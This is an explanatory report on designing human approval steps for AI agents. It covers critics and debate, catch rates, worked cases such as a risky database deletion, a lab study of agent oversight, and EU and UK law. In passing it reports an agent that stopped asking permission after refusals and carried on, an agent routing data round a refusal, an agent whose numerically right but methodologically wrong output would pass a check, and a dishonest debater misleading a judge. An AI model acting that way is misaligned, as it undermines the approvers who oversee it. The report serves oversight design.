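A full debate takes too long for most approval steps. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read, while people in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 to 39 seconds to decide on a request. A single 100-word critique takes about 25 seconds to read. Elasky and colleagues' result suggests that such a critique could provide most of the benefit of a full debate, although their judges were AIs and didn't get tired.

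Elasky and colleagues recount that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code behind a paper and found errors there, which they didn't expect human reviewers to do. One scientist said that the AI seemed right that a check was missing, but couldn't be certain without reading all the code, because the check might have been somewhere else.

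An approver in a hurry will often be in that scientist's position, and may side with the critic. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of harmful actions and 10% of safe ones. An approver who always follows it approves 10% of harmful actions and 90% of safe ones, for a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. That is far better than most people achieved in the studies of approval prompts, but the person adds nothing, since the software could have blocked the same actions without asking. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) accordingly recommends testing whether an oversight method beats deferring to the AI under evaluation. Participants in that study became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

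Checking the critic is more important when harmful requests are rare. In most of the human experiments, the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer, so half the answers were wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the critic above will object to 9 of them and to 99 safe ones, so 11 out of 12 objections will be false alarms. Approvers may learn to dismiss them. But someone who reviews only those 108 requests can spend about nine times as long on each one as someone who reviews all 1,000 in the same total time.

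Debate is also better at settling facts than forecasts. If an agent asks to give a contractor access to customer data, a critic can point out that the account would also let the contractor delete data, and the approver can check this. Neither AI can prove in advance whether the contractor will misuse the data. Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could build a misleading forecast from steps that each look plausible. If a forecast depends on 20 independent events, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all of them happen is less than 0.1%.

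A critic also can't supply a fact that neither AI has, such as a colleague's plan to use the database this afternoon. If the critic reads the same web page that misled the agent, the page may mislead it too. Even a complete solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments wouldn't make debate suitable for every action. UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes such a solution and good human input, but still claims a sufficient result only for low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous.

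The most useful critique for an approver makes a specific claim and comes with a way to check it. If the critique is that a function fails on a certain input, for example, the software can run the function on that input. The critic should also be able to report that it found no serious problem, and the team should measure how often those reports are correct.

Because the right decision on a real request is often unknown, the team can test the critic with planted bad actions and harmless controls. Some approvers should see the critique, and others only the ordinary prompt. The team should also attach a false objection to a few of the harmless actions, such as a quotation of a line that isn't in the file. Approvers who refuse those actions are following the critic without checking it.

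## Deciding where human approval belongs: worked cases and legal tests

Before adding anything to an approval step, a designer needs to know what is wrong with it. A critic's objection won't help much if the approver has no time to check it, nor will extra time if the approver can't see the fact that should decide the case. Four questions help identify the problem, and they are best asked in this order because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

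1. Can the approver see what makes the action acceptable or unacceptable? If not, show it, or send the request to someone who already knows it.
2. Can the approver check it in the time they will really spend? If not, attach evidence that shortens the check, move the approval to the plan, or use an automatic check.
3. Will a mistake show soon, and can people still undo it then? If so, the agent can often act first and a person can check afterwards. If not, look for a way to make the action reversible.
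4. How many requests will the same person answer, and how many will be bad? If there are many and nearly all are fine, let rules or software handle the routine ones.

If no remedy works, the organisation can forbid the action, or someone with the authority to do so can openly accept the risk.

An approver who refuses a bad action for the right reason must be able to see the problem, have time for a check that reveals it, and actually do the check. The catch rate is therefore roughly

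catch rate = share of problems visible × share of those the check reveals × share of requests checked

Suppose the shares are 90%, 30% and 50%, which gives a catch rate of 13.5%. A reminder that made the approver check every request would only raise the catch rate to 27%. Evidence that let the same quick check reveal 90% of the visible problems would raise it to about 40%.

### Five actions

The table applies the questions to five actions, each presented as an ordinary approval prompt. The ratings are judgements, because none of the approval experiments reports a catch rate for these actions. The discussion of each case gives the closest measurement, where one exists.

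| Action | Deciding facts visible | Checkable in time | Errors show soon | Reversible | Requests | Information in an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight, with price and date shown | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Depends on the fare | Few | High |
| Deleting rows in a production database | Hardly | Yes, once visible | Often | Only with a backup | Some, nearly all fine | Low |
| Sending out a report built from private files | No | Yes, once visible | Rarely | No | Some, nearly all fine | Close to none |
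| Merging a large code change | Yes | No | Sometimes | The code, but not all its effects | Many, some faulty | Low |
| Adopting a hiring policy for a year | The text, but not the effects | No | No | Only for later applicants | One | Low |

**Booking a flight.** Approval before payment works well here, and the designer should keep it. Travellers know their own plans, can check the date and price against those plans in seconds, and lose their own money if they are careless. The software should copy the airports, passenger name, total price and refund conditions from the airline's payment page instead of relying on the agent's description. Approval then shows that the traveller accepts this flight, but not that it is the best one, because the agent chose which flights to present.

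Yan's study showed that people sometimes accept extras they never requested even when the price is visible, so the prompt should list any extras separately from the fare.

**Deleting rows.** Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove test accounts, and it proposes `DELETE FROM users WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`. The command would delete every user whose email contains "test", including a customer at `greatest.hits@example.com`. The approval prompt shows the command but doesn't show which users would be deleted. If the software first counted the matching rows and reported 412 when the developer expected about 40, the mistake would be obvious.

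The best remedy is to make the deletion reversible. The software can hide the rows for 30 days before erasing them, and block any deletion above a set size. Someone who checks afterwards can then undo most of the harm, so approval beforehand matters much less.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, 76.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never allow a deletion. But the people in Yan's study, who didn't work in software, were no warier of a permanent deletion than of a cheap purchase. Because the two groups differ and the practitioners were describing their own habits, a designer should test for this extra care rather than assume it. The study recommends that prompts state whether people can undo an action and how.

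**Sending the report.** As in the invoice example, the prompt shows a file name and a recipient but not where the data came from. The software should show the file's origin, block anything that clearly breaks the user's instruction, and forbid sending files of unknown origin to outsiders. If the report needs only totals, the agent can work from a copy that contains only those.

A refusal has to cover the outcome as well as the action, because an agent forbidden to send `report.csv` might paste the same rows into an email. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests during debugging, the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The study suggests that software offer two kinds of refusal, such as "don't read my passwords file" and "don't attempt anything that requires my password".

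The difference can be large. People using Hossain and colleagues' best screen refused 76% of unsafe requests. If the agent responded to a quarter of those refusals by sending the data through a route that needs no approval, the approval step would prevent only 57% of the leaks.

**Merging the code.** The approver can see all 2,000 lines but can't check them in the time an approval prompt usually gets. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." A team can get part of the approval at the design stage, when there are two pages to read, and attach evidence to the finished code, such as tests based on the original requirements and a critic's objections written as checks that software can run. Releasing the change to 1% of users first limits the harm from whatever the tests miss. The approver then judges whether the evidence is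 good enough, which is a much smaller job than ruling out every flaw.

**The hiring policy.** Suppose an agent has analysed a company's past applications and proposes that, for the next year, software reject every applicant who scores below the middle on an online test. The head of personnel has only this one request to review and can read it carefully, so fatigue isn't a problem. But nobody knows yet whether the policy selects better employees, and the company will never see how the rejected applicants would have performed.

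The company can shorten the delay by turning the year into a trial. It can apply the test to last year's applicants to see whom it would have rejected, and interview a random sample of the people the policy rejects now. If a quarter of those people would have passed an interview, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The company should forbid automatic rejections until the trial is over. If the head of personnel approves the full year without a trial, the approval records who accepted the risk but provides almost no evidence that the policy is good.

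### What approvers needed in a biology laboratory

To answer the question about visibility, a designer has to know which facts determine whether the work is acceptable. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe how hard that can be even for experts. They observed a computational biology team testing how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory tasks.

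In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted range, so an output check would have passed it. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The numbers were right because that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

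In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The researcher devised a useful check by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. In a walking fly the legs alternate, so if the lines don't move in opposite directions, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot takes seconds to read, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

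Even this check can miss an error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines would still alternate and the plot would look fine.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, but they found that builders still emphasise it, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than providing a usable account of what the agent has done.

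A complete log cannot replace such an account. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

The fieldwork can't show how often approvers miss such problems. The team reviewed test runs after the agents had finished, and had far more time and expertise than most people who answer approval prompts. The fly example is therefore more worrying for ordinary approval steps, where the person may see only the final numbers.

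### What the law requires of human oversight

Legal rules mostly apply to decisions about people and to systems that could seriously harm them. Of the five actions, these rules most clearly affect the hiring policy, although data protection law also restricts what the private report may contain.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

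These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems used in employment fall under the earlier date, which was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though police and border control may be exempt. If each person's approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, approval by both has a ratio of 0.25 when they make independent mistakes, but the ratio stays at 0.5 when the second person always agrees with the first.

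Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards that may include a right to human intervention.

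Adding a person at the end doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The fines can be large. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that Uber did not tell drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed and, according to a news report carried by Euronext, denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. A company in such a dispute needs records of who reviewed each case and what they looked at.

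The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that EU governments also want to simplify data protection law, so designers should check the law's current wording.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

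The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains this test in draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the authority to change it,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- consider the relevant data behind the decision.

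These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO also warns that profiling can be too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance "forthcoming".

Designing a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement in its later decisions, so the head of personnel's approval of the hiring policy wouldn't make each rejection a human decision. Setting a simple rule in advance may count, however. The ICO's example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept, and a fixed requirement that van drivers hold a driving licence might qualify for the same reason.

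| Task feature | EU AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | UK test and draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Overseers can monitor the system and interpret its output | Not mentioned | Reviewer considers the relevant data |
| Ease of checking | Overseers understand the system's limits | Not mentioned | Training, and a warning about complex profiles |
| Delay | Overseers can detect unexpected performance during use | Not mentioned | Review comes before the effect, but nothing on slow consequences |
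| Reversibility | Overseers can override, reverse or stop | Human intervention as a possible safeguard | Reviewer can still change the decision |
| Repetition | Awareness of over-reliance | Not mentioned | Every decision needs review, with no limit on the number |
| Base rate and catch rate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three depend on how serious the possible effects are. None limits how many cases one person may review, and the UK's requirement that every decision be reviewed can give reviewers so many cases that they stop reading them. If 2,000 people apply for a job and a proper review takes five minutes, one recruiter needs more than four working weeks to review them all. A recruiter with two days would have less than 30 seconds for each person.

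Subject to some restrictions, UK law lets an organisation that can't review every case properly be honest about this by treating the decision as automated, telling people about it, and letting them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. This concentrates human effort on fewer cases but misses people who don't know they have grounds to complain. The option may be limited in recruitment because, according to a summary on Mondaq, the ICO expects genuine human involvement in hiring decisions.

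### Who answers for a bad approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Green argues that people usually can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them, so the policies let governments adopt faulty algorithms without fixing them. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

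Catch rates in approval experiments range from 14% to about 76% depending on the people, the actions and the screen, so the experiments support the premise for some tasks and not others. Whether a weak review does net harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 1,000 benefit claims a year and reviewers catch 14% of these errors, leaving 860. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers help 140 people. But if lawmakers let the algorithm replace caseworkers only because they were promised human review, and the caseworkers wrongly rejected 300 claims a year, then 560 more people are wrongly denied benefits each year.

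Another objection is that reviewers can be blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who supervise AI agents. The developer who approved `DELETE FROM users WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` would be easy to blame, even though the prompt never showed how many customer records the command would delete.

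Companies can pass blame along in the same way. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have too much freedom to shift liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

A human approver who catches few problems may still be worth keeping. Someone who loses a job or a benefit can demand reasons from a named official and ask that official to change the decision. An approver with real authority can also halt everything once a problem becomes known, even if they would have missed it when reviewing a single request. And people who have to sign for an action have a motive to demand better evidence first. These are arguments more than findings, since Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, and Yan didn't test whether people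 review more carefully when they must answer for the result.

Human review can also be worth paying for when it catches few of the harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 would cause a $1 million loss and the approver stops 14% of those, each review saves an average of $140, which easily covers the cost of a few minutes of work. The calculation fails if the organisation, because it has an approver, drops a better safeguard, such as an automatic check that stops most of the same actions.

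Holding an approver accountable is fair only if they could have acted differently. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and expertise, and specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest its output. They also recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations secure the right to inspect the vendor's logs, because they may not get access after an accident.

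An approval record can divide responsibility by listing what each person checked or vouched for. For the database deletion, it could show that the developer compared the row count with the expected number and looked at a sample, while the head of engineering vouched for the backup and the approval step's catch rate. If the backup turns out to be empty, the record shows that the developer wasn't responsible for checking it.
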